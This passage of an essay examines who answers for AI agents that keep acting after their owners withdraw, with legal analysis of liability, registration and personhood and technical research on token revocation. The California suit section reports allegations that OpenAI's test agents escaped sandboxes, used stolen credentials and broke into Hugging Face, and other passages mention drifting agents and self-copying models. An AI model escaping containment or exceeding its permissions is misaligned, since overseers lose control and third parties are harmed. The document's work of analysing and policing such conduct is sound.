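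Yao distinguishes three kinds of interaction. In *pure tool use*, the user controls each step, and the ordinary rules on defective products apply. In *collaboration*, the user either sets a goal and leaves the means to the agent, or carries out the agent's recommendations. In *autonomous drift*, the agent changes its aims or takes steps of its own without checking with the user. Yao's example, based on allegations in lawsuits against Character Technologies, is a companion chatbot that comes to encourage self-harm over many conversations, although nobody asked it to.

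For drift, Yao borrows the rule that limits an employer's liability when an employee, such as a delivery driver, abandons the job for his own purposes (a "frolic"). Yao treats a drifting agent the same way, so the user is no longer liable. The developer is strictly liable (liable without proof of carelessness) because it designed a system that could depart from the plan without having to check with anyone.

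A court would use the agent's log to classify the harmful step. It would check whether a person set an overall goal, whether a chain of smaller goals and actions connects that goal to the step, whether the step was within the agent's permissions, and whether the agent did something risky, such as making a legal commitment, without asking for confirmation.

Yao applies this to Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He said he couldn't pay that, but later paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Yao doesn't count this as drift, since the sponsorship was a means to the goal Heyneman had set. The developer or deployer may still be liable if the agent had no spending cap and never had to ask for approval.

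The wholesaler's agent wouldn't count as drifting either. After the wholesaler changed its mind, the agent kept pursuing its original goal of keeping the shelves stocked, using a valid credential. So the category in which Yao is hardest on developers leaves out the typical withdrawn agent, which causes trouble by doing what it was first told to do.

Yao's proposed standard of care for developers fits better. It would require an agent to get confirmation before risky acts, show how certain it is, check periodically that it's still doing what the user wants, and keep tamper-evident logs. Yao also suggests renewing permissions, because a single prompt at setup does little for an agent that then runs on a schedule. An agent that needed new permission every month would stop within a month of its owner's disappearance. It might still have placed all three of the wholesaler's orders, which came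 within two days.

I doubt the step from frolic to strict liability, though.

A driver who causes damage while off on personal business is still liable for it, and the employer escapes liability only because there is someone else to sue. When the same rule releases the user of a software agent, no one takes the user's place, so the developer's liability has to come from product law alone. Many American courts find a design defective only if the maker could reasonably have adopted a safer one, which brings back much of the question of whether the maker took reasonable care. Yao acknowledges that no court has tested the framework and that it can't compensate anyone if the liable party has no money.

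Two further points support Yao on developers. California's AB 316, which Yao discusses, stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves simply by saying that it acted autonomously. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that a user's failure to step in shouldn't excuse a developer whose design hid the actions of the agent's sub-agents from the user.

### What the EU's product liability directive covers

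European law has gone further than American law in making developers pay without proof of fault. The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces a 1985 law written mainly for physical goods. According to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the new directive into national law. It covers products that reach the market after that date, and the 1985 rules still govern older ones.

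Under the directive, software is a product whether it is installed on the customer's device or runs in the cloud as a subscription, and the developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. This removes a difficulty that remains in the United States, where a hosted agent could plausibly be either a product or a service. Gabison and Xian (2025) explain in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* that harm from products there usually leads to strict liability, while harm from services usually requires proof of negligence.

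A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after release. A recital (an introductory paragraph that helps courts interpret the text) adds that a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour.

Ordinarily a manufacturer can avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it released the product. This defence isn't available for defects caused by software, updates or a lack of necessary safety updates, if these were within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer has control while it can supply updates, itself or through someone else. Most developers of hosted agents would therefore remain open to liability while they run the service, subject to a general limit of ten years from release, or 25 for injuries that are slow to appear.

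Suppose a man cancels a home assistant that manages his files. The company confirms the cancellation, but the agent keeps running on the company's servers and deletes his family photographs, following an old instruction to free up space. He has a good argument that people are entitled to expect a cancelled agent to stop. He could recover the cost of restoring the pictures, unless he could restore them for free from a backup. The company couldn't rely on its terms of service, because the directive bars companies from using contracts to limit their liability to an injured person.

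Responsibility can also move to anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service, because the modifier becomes a manufacturer too. Where product-safety rules set no threshold, a change is substantial if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's risk assessment didn't foresee, and also creates or increases a hazard. Rebuilding a purchasing agent to control warehouse machinery and selling the result would probably qualify, but changing its reorder level from 200 units to 300 wouldn't. The new manufacturer isn't liable if it proves that the harm came from a part it didn't modify. An AI system's continuous learning can also be a substantial modification, and the original manufacturer stays liable if the learning happens within that manufacturer's control.

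If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can also claim against the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. If the injured person can't identify any such company in the EU, a distributor becomes liable if it doesn't name one, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked. If everyone liable is insolvent or has ceased to exist, member states may use or create compensation schemes, preferably without public money, but they don't have to, so the injured person could end up with nothing.

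None of the three suppliers could recover under the directive. Only human beings can claim, and only for death or injury, damage to property they don't use exclusively for work, and loss of data they don't use for work. An unpaid invoice is pure economic loss, which the directive leaves to other law. American product liability law generally excludes it too. Strict liability for developers would help the man with the photographs but would not shift the $80,000 loss.

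### Providers and deployers under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates conduct before anything goes wrong. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that "providers" are developers and "deployers" are users. Providers of high-risk systems must build them so that people can oversee and interrupt them, and must correct or disable a system that breaks the rules. Blycha and colleagues note that providers must also assess the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse, which might well include an owner forgetting that an agent is running. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to supervise the system, and suspend it and tell the provider if it becomes dangerous.

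Most of this isn't yet in force. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in listed fields such as employment, education and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products under EU safety law. Buying stock isn't one of the listed fields, so these duties probably wouldn't apply to the wholesaler's agent even then.

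Two new bans on generating or manipulating certain harmful material have applied since 2 December 2026. The law firm Cooley explains that providers must have reasonable safeguards and correct misuse that they observe or others report, while a deployer breaks the ban only by using the system for the forbidden purpose. A similar rule for abandoned agents would suit developers' position fairly well, since it would require them to act on misuse they observe or learn of from others.

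The AI Act doesn't give victims a general right to compensation. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued two OpenAI entities in San Francisco Superior Court over what their own agents did during testing. OpenAI had announced in July that its AI had escaped an isolated test environment and used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). In an August report, the company acknowledged that experimental models had also compromised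 parts of its own research systems.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of the escape, that the attack was entirely foreseeable, and that the company has admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the allegation that only 27 of those incidents were public. Smalley's *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (2026) reports a further allegation that OpenAI obstructed the state's investigation. OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone that the suit seems to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

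The case is at its earliest stage, and no court has made findings. Bonta discussed it in his newsletter on 22 November, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The state is relying on laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance. It is seeking court orders, repayment of improper gains and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, none of which are damages for Hugging Face.

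The suit may show how closely a company must watch agents on its own systems. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. If that's right, a company can have full power to shut down an agent on its own computers and not know that it needs to. The suit won't show what a developer owes when a customer disappears, because OpenAI was both the developer and the deployer.

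### Objections and replies

Downloadable models are the hardest case for this view. A deployer can download a model's weights and run an agent on its own office computer, with no outside host and no way for the developer to switch it off. Blycha and colleagues also cite research from Anthropic, published in October 2026, on whether models may be able to copy themselves without access to a data centre. The EU directive partly addresses the problem by keeping commercial developers liable for defects that existed at release, but not where they can't control whether a safety update is installed. Free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity is exempt, and a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for its defects instead. No version of this view provides a way to switch off an agent on a private machine, and if its operator is unknown, the victim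 may have nobody to pursue.

Another objection is that developers can't see what every agent is for. An agent that runs once a quarter looks much like an abandoned one, and a developer liable for every forgotten agent might shut down useful ones or read its customers' messages to protect itself. The best reply is that the developer doesn't need to know the agent's purpose. It could ask the account holder to confirm every few months that the agent should continue, and pause it if nobody answers. It could also act on reports from outsiders. If a supplier reports that the wholesaler has closed and its agent is still ordering, the developer knows enough to investigate. Holding the developer responsible for later orders is much easier to defend than holding it responsible for the first one.

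Developers would also point to their contracts. Greenwood (2026), in *Loyal Agent Evals*, observes that AI providers generally don't accept the role of a fiduciary agent in their consumer terms. Such terms often make the user responsible for what the agent does. That may be fair between a developer and a business customer, since the customer chose the task. But a supplier never agreed to those terms, so the terms alone don't defeat its claim. A user's promise to reimburse the developer is worth little once the user has disappeared, so developers have their own reason to find out when that happens.

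For business losses, a court would have to decide whether a hosting developer owes outsiders a duty of care against purely financial loss once it knows that an agent's principal has gone. The best claimant would be a supplier that filled an order without knowing that another supplier had warned the developer and got no response, since a supplier that knew enough to send the warning would usually stop filling orders. In the EU, courts will have to decide whether an agent that keeps running after cancellation is defective, and member states must publish final appeal judgments under the directive. Developers could settle the dispute about false alarms by asking the owners of long-running agents to confirm them, pausing those that nobody confirms, and counting how many of the paused agents somebody wants back.

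## The view that every AI agent needs a registered responsible person

A developer can only ask an owner to confirm an agent if it knows who the owner is. Some writers would go further and require a named person or company to register as answerable for any AI agent before anyone could run it. Countries already have such a rule for lorries, so if a driver vanishes after a crash, the lorry can still be traced to somebody through its number plate.

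Shruti Rajagopalan, a senior research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, makes a detailed case for this view in an article whose abstract Marginal Revolution published. She thinks the question of how to enforce the law when an agent causes harm matters much more than the agent's legal status.

### Deployments with nobody to sue

Rajagopalan sorts deployments by who developed and deployed the agent. In some cases one firm does both, as OpenAI did with the agents that broke into Hugging Face. In others a developer supplies the software to a separate deployer and both are easy to identify, as with the wholesaler. In still others nobody can identify a developer or a deployer.

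She tests each kind of deployment against agency law, products liability, enterprise liability, negligence and strict liability. When no developer or deployer can be identified, all five fail because there is no one to bear the responsibility, though they fail at different points.

Each theory of liability would fail if the party it requires were missing or couldn't be found. Agency law requires a principal, products liability a manufacturer or seller, and negligence someone who was careless. Enterprise liability, which makes a business bear the losses its activities tend to cause, requires a business. Even under strict liability, the victim has to find a defendant, so Yao's proposal to make developers strictly liable for drifting agents would not help someone harmed by an agent whose developer can't be identified.

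The economist Tyler Cowen and Pearson, in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, call an agent "untethered" when nobody can usefully trace its acts to an accountable person or institution. They say this can happen when the owner dies, when the creator lives in a country beyond the reach of ordinary law, or when a chain of sub-agents grows so long that no one can connect the last to the first. It can also happen when the agent belongs to a shell company that anyone can look up but that has no money.

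The shell company shows that an unknown owner and a known owner who can't pay are separate problems. If the wholesaler dissolves while its agent keeps ordering, every supplier knows whose agent it was, and the developer may still be easy to find, so the suppliers would learn nothing new from a register of names. They would need money set aside beforehand and a way to stop the agent, and Rajagopalan's proposal covers both.

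### Six layers from transport law

Her remedy has six layers: registration, identification, verification, financial responsibility, lifecycle traceability and suspension. She assembles them from the rules for aircraft, ships, drones, driverless cars and motor carriers, which are companies that move goods or passengers by road.

Registration records the person responsible for an agent. Identification requires the agent to present its registered identifier whenever it acts, so that the websites it visits and the companies it trades with can find out who that person is. Aircraft need both, because the national register names the owner and the mark on the fuselage lets anyone look up the entry. Verification checks that an identifier is genuine.

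In a passage that Pearson quotes, Rajagopalan would require the responsible party to show financial backing "calibrated to the scope of the agent's permitted activity" before the agent holds a wallet or makes payments. American trucking companies similarly have to file proof of insurance before they carry other people's goods. An agent that can order $40,000 of kettles would need far more cover than one that books restaurant tables.

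Lifecycle traceability keeps a record of the agent over time, much as an aircraft's papers follow it from one owner to the next. Suspension lets an authority halt the activity. In October 2023, California suspended the permits of the driverless-taxi company Cruise after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Cruise complied, and it had reason to because it wanted its permits back. The owner of an abandoned agent may never read the notice, so the suspension would have to work through the companies that host the agent and handle its payments.

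Ships are the closest parallel to an agent whose principal has gone. A court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay the people it harmed. Rajagopalan points out that this worked "even when the owner was insolvent, beyond the jurisdiction, or unknown". But a ship is valuable and can be in only one place at a time, whereas an agent's software may be worth nothing and a copy may be running somewhere else. A court would do better to seize the agent's wallet, if it has one, so financial responsibility probably matters more for agents than for ships.

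### Identifying the human and identifying the software

A register of agents also assumes that people can tell where one agent ends and another begins. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib doubt this in *How to Count AIs*, an article hosted by the Institute for Law & AI, and give a hypothetical set in 2030. A householder accepts an app's offer to speed up the home internet. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and brings in a group of small, cheap agents. Three months later the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. By then the small agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the agent that approved the change.

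Arbel and his co-authors distinguish two kinds of identification. *Thin* identification ties each of an AI's acts to a human principal, much as banks must know who their customers are. *Thick* identification sorts the AIs themselves into separate, lasting units with stable goals. Rajagopalan's register would provide thin identification. Arbel and his co-authors think this won't be enough, since capable agents will sometimes do harmful things without telling any human, and penalising the human won't always prevent this. They want the law to penalise the software directly, which works only if the penalty lands on the software that misbehaved.

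Arbel and colleagues propose the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AIs run. It could own property, make contracts and go to court. The owner would give a digital certificate to an AI manager, which could pass narrower permissions to other AIs. The law would treat an act as the A-corp's only if it carried the certificate. The AIs would need the A-corp's money for their own goals, so they'd have a reason to share control only with AIs that had the same goals. Arbel and colleagues expect stable, identifiable units to emerge from this.

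If the wholesaler had bought its stock through an A-corp, any order carrying a live certificate would have been the A-corp's own, whatever the owner had privately decided, so it would have mattered whether anyone had cancelled the certificate on Monday. If the owner had later disappeared, suppliers could still have claimed against the A-corp's property, which is an advantage over a register that leads only to the name of someone who has died.

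Cowen and Pearson reply that the A-corp needs an owner on record, and an untethered agent has none. They also describe an "incidence problem", a gap between what decides and what pays. Software could act without its certificate, spread its business over several A-corps, or leak its key so that a signature no longer identified anyone in particular.

The vanished sub-agents may be easier to deal with. Blycha and colleagues would register AI systems as legal objects, each tied to an identified person. For military systems, they describe a scheme that gives each sub-agent its own entry beneath the system that created it, so that an investigator could trace an act to a commander after the sub-agent is gone. The same method would help the householder's investigators, as long as every agent in the chain made the entries.

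For unpaid bills, thin identification, which links an agent to a human or company, is mostly enough. A supplier who is owed $25,000 wants someone solvent to collect from, and doesn't care whether seventeen copies count as one agent or seventeen.

### What legal personhood would add

If the law made an AI agent a legal person, a victim could sue it, and it could own money to pay damages. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) add that businesses might be more willing to deal with agents they could sue for breach of contract.

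Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can divide and assign as needed, without first deciding whether an AI is conscious. In their view, an AI with an owner can remain property. Their hard case is a self-funding agent that causes harm years after its owner has died. They would give agents without owners a default legal status modeled on that of ships, so that a court could seize an agent's funds or "arrest" its software.

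Leibo and colleagues contrast the ship with the Whanganui River in New Zealand, which became a legal person in 2017. Local Māori regard the river as an ancestor, and the law recognises people's duty to look after it. Two people speak for the river, one nominated by the Crown and one by the Māori tribes connected with it. They suggest that a family might one day feel a similar duty towards an AI trained on a dead grandmother's diaries. Guardianship would also suit an abandoned purchasing agent. A court could appoint someone to take over its accounts, pay its debts and switch it off.

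Rajagopalan would see the river as evidence for her view. She argues that non-human legal persons have worked for two thousand years because humans held office on their behalf. Her examples include the Roman *universitas* (a corporate body such as a town), the business corporation, the Hindu idol, the Islamic endowment known as a *waqf*, and the river. In each case the law could find, question, prosecute and replace the officeholders. An AI agent with nobody in charge, by contrast, can act without help but has no officeholder.

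She writes that personhood alone would supply "a caption without a representative, assets, or a mechanism for cessation". The caption is the title of a lawsuit. A supplier could file *Supplier A v. Purchasing Agent*, but no one would receive the papers or explain what had happened. If the supplier won, there might be no money to collect, and if the judge ordered the agent to stop, nobody would have the job of stopping it.

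The personhood that Leibo and colleagues propose is less bare than this, since they want the agent to have a registered address and funds that a court can take. They want arrangements that still work when no responsible owner exists, while Rajagopalan wants to make sure that one always does. Her version gives a victim more, but it depends on somebody having registered before the harm occurred.

Money could fill part of the gap. The historian Yuval Noah Harari asked what anyone could do to an AI agent that has no money to lose and no body to jail. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, who wants to let AI agents run companies, answered that an agent might fear bankruptcy or the loss of its assets. Cowen and Pearson take the idea seriously but recommend it only as a thought experiment. Fines deter an agent only if it values money, expects to exist later and keeps its money where a court can reach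 it. Compensation requires only that the money is available, even if the agent doesn't care about losing it.

Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank explains how owners could get round capital requirements in an abstract on Legal Theory Blog (*Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*, 2026). AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so an owner can spread one business over many of them, each with very little capital. When one causes a large loss, the victim can recover only what that entity holds. Many entities will also run on the same model, so one defect could make them all fail together and leave an insurer with all the claims at once.

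Others object to AI personhood on principle. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths*, finds that neither the practical nor the moral reasons for granting it are strong enough yet. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, call it unjustified and disastrous, and their recommendations include control by natural persons and registration. Idaho has barred it. According to *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, the senator behind the law argued that personhood for machines would confuse courts and undermine natural rights.

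### Who would register

The people most likely to abandon an agent are also the least likely to register it. Someone who releases an agent to run scams, for example, won't give the government their name. Cowen and Pearson concede that a register would mostly catch "the agent that was mostly law-abiding to begin with".

Rajagopalan would enforce registration through the providers an agent needs. Under maritime law, a ship without a nationality faces enforcement for that reason alone. She would likewise treat an agent that can't show a registration as a "stateless vessel, presumptively unlawful", which "every compliant provider may refuse". Operating outside the system would then become harder with each provider that joined.

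Cowen and Pearson would begin enforcing registration through computing power, since every agent needs it. They also consider making businesses liable for what any unregistered agent they deal with does, which would scare most of them into checking whether agents are registered. But an unregistered agent could still run on privately owned hardware, rent computers from a foreign company that ignores the rules, use stolen credentials, or pay a person with no savings to open an account for it.

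James Broughel, writing in August 2026, defends this kind of enforcement by comparing it to the rules that make banks identify their customers. Criminals evade those rules with fake identities and shell companies, but he notes that nobody concludes banks should stop asking. He judges a rule by whether it improves behaviour at the margin. He accepts that if fully untethered agents become common, policies like this one will mostly miss them.

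In *Agents, Inc*, Werbach instead proposes giving limited liability to owners who register their agents, which courts could take away from those who abused it. This might attract individuals, but the wholesaler is presumably a company that already has limited liability, so it would gain little. Zucca's problem also applies, because an owner could register hundreds of agents and get a separate liability shield for each.

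The objection is much weaker for agents that people abandon by accident. The wholesaler had nothing to hide and would have registered its agent if its suppliers had insisted. A person who later dies or goes bankrupt would probably have done the same. But the entry would then go out of date. American aircraft registrations expire after seven years unless the owner renews them, and an agent's would have to expire much sooner. A lapsed entry would stop an agent much as an unanswered request from its developer could, but it would work through every host and payment company that checked the register. Expiry may therefore do more good than the ability to look up a name. Whether an entry marked "revoked" would count as notice to the suppliers is a separate question of agency law.

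### Privacy, cost and borders

If a public list linked every agent to its owner, competitors could watch what the wholesaler was buying, and strangers could see which clinic somebody's assistant had been contacting. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu describe a way to avoid this, from a workshop of 25 specialists in August 2026. Each agent would have a pseudonymous identifier, and a third-party registry would record which person or company it belonged to. As with a number plate, a business could see that the agent was registered without learning whose it was, and the registry would trace the owner when necessary. A neutral custodian could hold more sensitive data and release it only through legal process after the agent had caused harm.

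Checks would vary with the risk, just as people need identification to open a bank account but not to pay cash for a sandwich. A supplier could ignore the identifier, confirm that one exists, or ask for details such as what the agent may do and who authorised it. The design needs no new law, because companies could adopt it themselves using existing technical standards. This makes it easier to start than Rajagopalan's scheme, but also weaker, because an unregistered agent could go on trading with anyone who doesn't check.

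Hadfield and colleagues point out that a registration system would have to handle agents that copy themselves or merge, and agents that last 20 milliseconds or 20 years. Registering each 20-millisecond agent by hand would be impractical, so a workable register would probably list the deployment and its owner and let short-lived copies inherit the entry.

Nobody seems to have measured what this would cost. A fee or capital requirement that a wholesaler could easily afford could be too much for the thousands of hobbyists who run an open-source agent called OpenClaw on their own machines. Cowen and Pearson compare capital requirements to a tax and warn that a high one would push activity towards places with lighter rules. They prefer insurance, which lets drivers cover a serious crash without keeping enough cash to pay for one. But an insurer would need the agent's record of past claims to set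 a fair price, and an agent that can take on a new identity can leave that record behind.

Many shipowners register in countries they have little connection with because the fees and rules suit them, and an agent's owner could do the same. Cowen and Pearson add that software could split its activities between countries far more easily than a company can. Ports respond by inspecting arriving foreign ships. A host or supplier could similarly decide which countries' registers to trust, but would probably need some agreement between governments to do it consistently. Cryptocurrency gives agents another way around registration rules. Hadfield and colleagues note that it has no identity checks and that payments can't be reversed.

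### Registration rules and bills by December 2026

No country appears to have enacted a general duty to register AI agents. Forkast (2026) reports that none has passed a comprehensive statute on them, and that American companies face a patchwork of state laws. California has laws that stop defendants from blaming the AI and that regulate large developers, but they set no registration standard for agents, according to a separate Forkast article. The laws on advanced AI in California, New York and Illinois concern transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). New York has opened a register of large AI developers, The Paypers reports, but the register doesn't cover the agents their customers run.

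Two bills in the US Congress come closer to this view. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would set federal rules for consumer agents, The Regulatory Review reports. It includes a federal registry of "trusted" agents, which would also have to behave like fiduciaries, according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*. The registry would be useful to shoppers, but it differs from requiring every owner to register. The Stop Rogue AI Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in September 2026, seeks national standards for finding, monitoring and shutting down dangerous agents on government and corporate networks, according to IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026). It deals more with suspending agents than with who pays.

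Technical work is further along. Srinivasan (2026) reports that NIST, the US standards agency, began an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 and made agent identity a priority. NIST's concept paper explains how existing identity standards could be adapted for systems of many agents. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) argues that governments should build basic legal infrastructure, including agent registration and identification, before they settle the detailed rules.

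Argentina's Congress was considering Milei's proposal in August 2026, and Delaware officials had published their own in July. Delaware's "AIC" would be a company that an AI agent directs, with a single human or corporate member who would have to keep it adequately capitalised. According to Fortune (2026), the AIC would keep a log of its activities and tell the businesses it deals with that it is a test entity. A committee including the state's attorney general and chief justice would decide which AICs to admit to a supervised trial. The member would owe the AIC's debts only if they had failed to fund it or had used it for fraud or deliberate lawbreaking.

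This comes close to what Rajagopalan asks for, because it provides a representative, assets and a record of what the agent did. It also depends heavily on one member. If that member dies or dissolves, the AIC has only the capital it already holds, and no one is responsible for adding more unless the state requires a successor.

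## Whether withdrawing an agent's authority makes it stop

Rajagopalan's suspension orders and a developer's power to pause an agent both depend on somebody being able to stop the software. The wholesaler could probably have prevented most of the trouble by cancelling its agent's credential at 09:00 on Monday. But a cancelled credential may keep working for a while, and some of the agent's work may no longer need it.

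### How a token stops working

Many online services that let software act for a customer use OAuth, a standard for giving software limited access without sharing the customer's password. Suppose an employee of the wholesaler logs in to a supplier's ordering system and approves the purchasing agent. The supplier's authorisation server then issues the agent two tokens. The agent attaches the *access token* to every order. When that token expires, usually within minutes or hours, the agent sends the *refresh token* to the server, which checks that the approval still stands and returns a new access token. Nobody has to log in again, so the agent can keep its access for months.

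Cancelling an agent's refresh token at the issuer makes the next renewal fail. The access token the agent already holds can keep working until it expires, because many services check only its signature and expiry time and never contact the issuer. If the agent renewed an hour-long token at 08:55 and the wholesaler cancelled the refresh token at 09:00, an order at 09:50 could still go through.

An issuer can shorten the time a revoked token keeps working by making tokens expire after about five minutes. A service can also ask the issuer about every token before accepting it or, where one agent got its permission from another, check every grant in the chain. According to *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026), each method slows transactions, and checking the chain takes longer the more agents it contains. The paper still favours asking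 the issuer in most cases, since network access is available almost everywhere.

*The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) calculates exposure, the number of unauthorised operations, as the agent's speed multiplied by the token's lifetime. With an hour-long token, an agent that makes ten calls a minute could make 600 calls before the token expires, and one that makes 1,000 calls a minute could make 60,000. South therefore suggests limiting how many operations a credential allows as well as how long it lasts. An operation limit would help with an agent that sends messages or deletes files quickly. But the wholesaler's agent placed only three disputed orders in two days, so a limit of 50 operations wouldn't have stopped any of them, though a spending limit might have.

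### When a service has the notice but doesn't apply it

Large systems often store approvals in several places to avoid asking the issuer each time, so the issuer has to send out a notice when someone cancels a permission. In *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) show how that notice can arrive and change nothing. They divide a cancellation into six stages. The issuer records it, queues a notice, and gets an acknowledgement that the notice arrived. The receiving server stores the notice. The gateways, which are the checkpoints between an agent and its tools, start refusing the agent and confirm that they have. Finally, nothing more happens under the old permission during a set observation period.

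To test this, the researchers set up eight gateways and two receiving servers, each of which passed cancellation notices to four gateways. After each cancellation, they sent 225 requests to change files or database records. When everything worked, the gateways refused all 225. The researchers then blocked the connection between one receiving server and its four gateways. That server still acknowledged and stored the notice, but its gateways let through all 112 requests assigned to them. The result was the same in all 30 rounds, and again when they rebuilt the system on separate machines. After they restored the connection, the gateways refused every request.

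The researchers decided in advance which requests went to which gateway, so the 112 results from their design and doesn't measure how often real systems fail. They also tested the fault on an AI agent that chose its own next step in ten file and database tasks. With the connection blocked, 344 of the calls the agent made after the cancellation went through, and 145 changes took effect. With normal delivery, the agent attempted 31 calls after the cancellation, and the gateways refused them all.

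Supplier C's cached status caused the same problem, so Supplier C received the notice at one time and would have started refusing orders at another. A dispute could depend on either time.

### Work that no longer needs the token

Cancelling an agent's token may not affect other credentials the agent has already obtained with it, tasks it has handed to sub-agents, orders it has queued, jobs it has scheduled or stock it has reserved. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) adds that a sub-agent can carry on after the agent above it has changed its plan, and that software may retry an operation when it can't tell whether the first attempt succeeded.

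Revoking a sub-agent's access is particularly difficult because some kinds of token let the holder make a more restricted copy for another agent without contacting the issuer. If the user later cancels the main agent's access, there's no clear way to immediately notify everyone who holds a copy. South calls revocation in such systems "largely unsolved". The Shared Signals Framework, a standard that companies can use to send each other security notices, is a partial remedy. Liu, Yu and Zhang sent their cancellations through it, and their experiment shows that the framework can deliver a notice but each recipient still has to act on it.

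Even on a single computer, a user can be told that an agent's command has stopped when it is still running. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) reports tests in which an agent was interrupted four seconds into a 30-second command. The software immediately reported that the command was "aborted before completion", but in all three attempts the command ran to the end and had its effect. When the program was forcibly shut down instead, the command stopped too, and the model was told to check what had happened. These were a handful of runs in a restricted test environment.

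*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a case in which the user sees accurate signs that the agent has stopped, but the action still happens. Suppose the wholesaler's agent reserves 400 kettles through an outside broker at 08:50 and leaves a message in the broker's queue to confirm the purchase. At 09:00 the wholesaler asks the agent to cancel its task, gets an acknowledgement, revokes the agent's token, and sees the program close. At 09:20 the broker's software reaches the message and buys the kettles.

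Agents commonly connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol and to other agents through the Agent2Agent Protocol. Zhu and Wang explain that under both protocols, cancellation is a request, and an acknowledgement doesn't prove that the work has ended. Their method gives each grant of permission a version number. When the principal withdraws permission, the issuer retires that number and stops creating new permissions under it. Every service that could complete an action must then block the old number and report what it had already accepted. The services must also account for any messages still travelling between them.

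The method gives one of three verdicts. *Quiescent* means every listed service has installed its block and accounted for earlier work. *Not quiescent* means there is evidence that something is still live, such as the message in the broker's queue. *Indeterminate* means evidence is missing, perhaps because a service can't report what it has accepted. Silence or a timeout never counts as success. Zhu and Wang argue that no method could do better with a service that reveals nothing, because from outside, a stopped service can look exactly like one that is about to act.

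The researchers tested the method on 17 cases. In two, the controller only cancelled the task, and an action the agent had already scheduled went through even though the cancellation had been acknowledged. In another, the controller retired the permission but no service blocked its use, and the action also went through. In two cases where the controller cancelled the task and retired the permission, the service refused the action. It still refused after a restart and when a second program tried to use an out-of-date record. Two cases with missing evidence came out as indeterminate. All 17 matched the expected outcomes, and a separate checking program rejected all 44 records that the researchers had deliberately falsified.

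These tests show that the method works as designed, but Zhu and Wang wrote the cases, the expected outcomes and the checker themselves, and the "actions" were harmless entries on a local machine. They didn't test a real supplier, scheduler or OAuth service. A verdict of quiescent covers only the services on the list, and it doesn't mean that anything they accepted before their blocks took effect was reversed. If the broker had bought the kettles at 08:59, stopping the agent wouldn't have reversed the purchase.

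### Why cancelling everything downstream removes too much

The wholesaler might decide to cancel every agent that had received work from its own. That would cause trouble if one of them also worked for somebody else. Suppose the wholesaler's purchasing agent, A, has permission to use a freight-booking agent, C. A shop that has nothing to do with the wholesaler has its own purchasing agent, B, which also uses C. The freight agent passes customs forms to a fourth agent, D. The permissions run like this:

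- A → C
- B → C
- C → D

*VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) proposes that withdrawing a permission should end an agent's authority only if every chain of permissions from a principal to that agent includes the withdrawn one. Let *G* be the whole network of permissions, *e* the withdrawn permission, and reach(*G*) the set of agents connected to a principal by at least one unbroken chain. The agents to cut off are then reach(*G*) minus reach(*G* without *e*).

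If the wholesaler withdraws A → C, the freight agent (C) still has permission from the shop's agent, and D still has permission from the freight agent. All four agents remain reachable, so none needs to be cut off. Cancelling everything downstream would cut off C and D, and the wholesaler's withdrawal would stop the shop's deliveries.

The answer changes if the shop withdraws its permission at the same time. A program that checked each withdrawal separately would find another route still open each time, so it would cut nobody off, even though the withdrawals together left no route.

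| Permission withdrawn | Agents that should lose authority | Cancelling everything downstream | Considering each withdrawal separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| A → C | None | C and D | None |
| A → C and B → C together | C and D | C and D | None |

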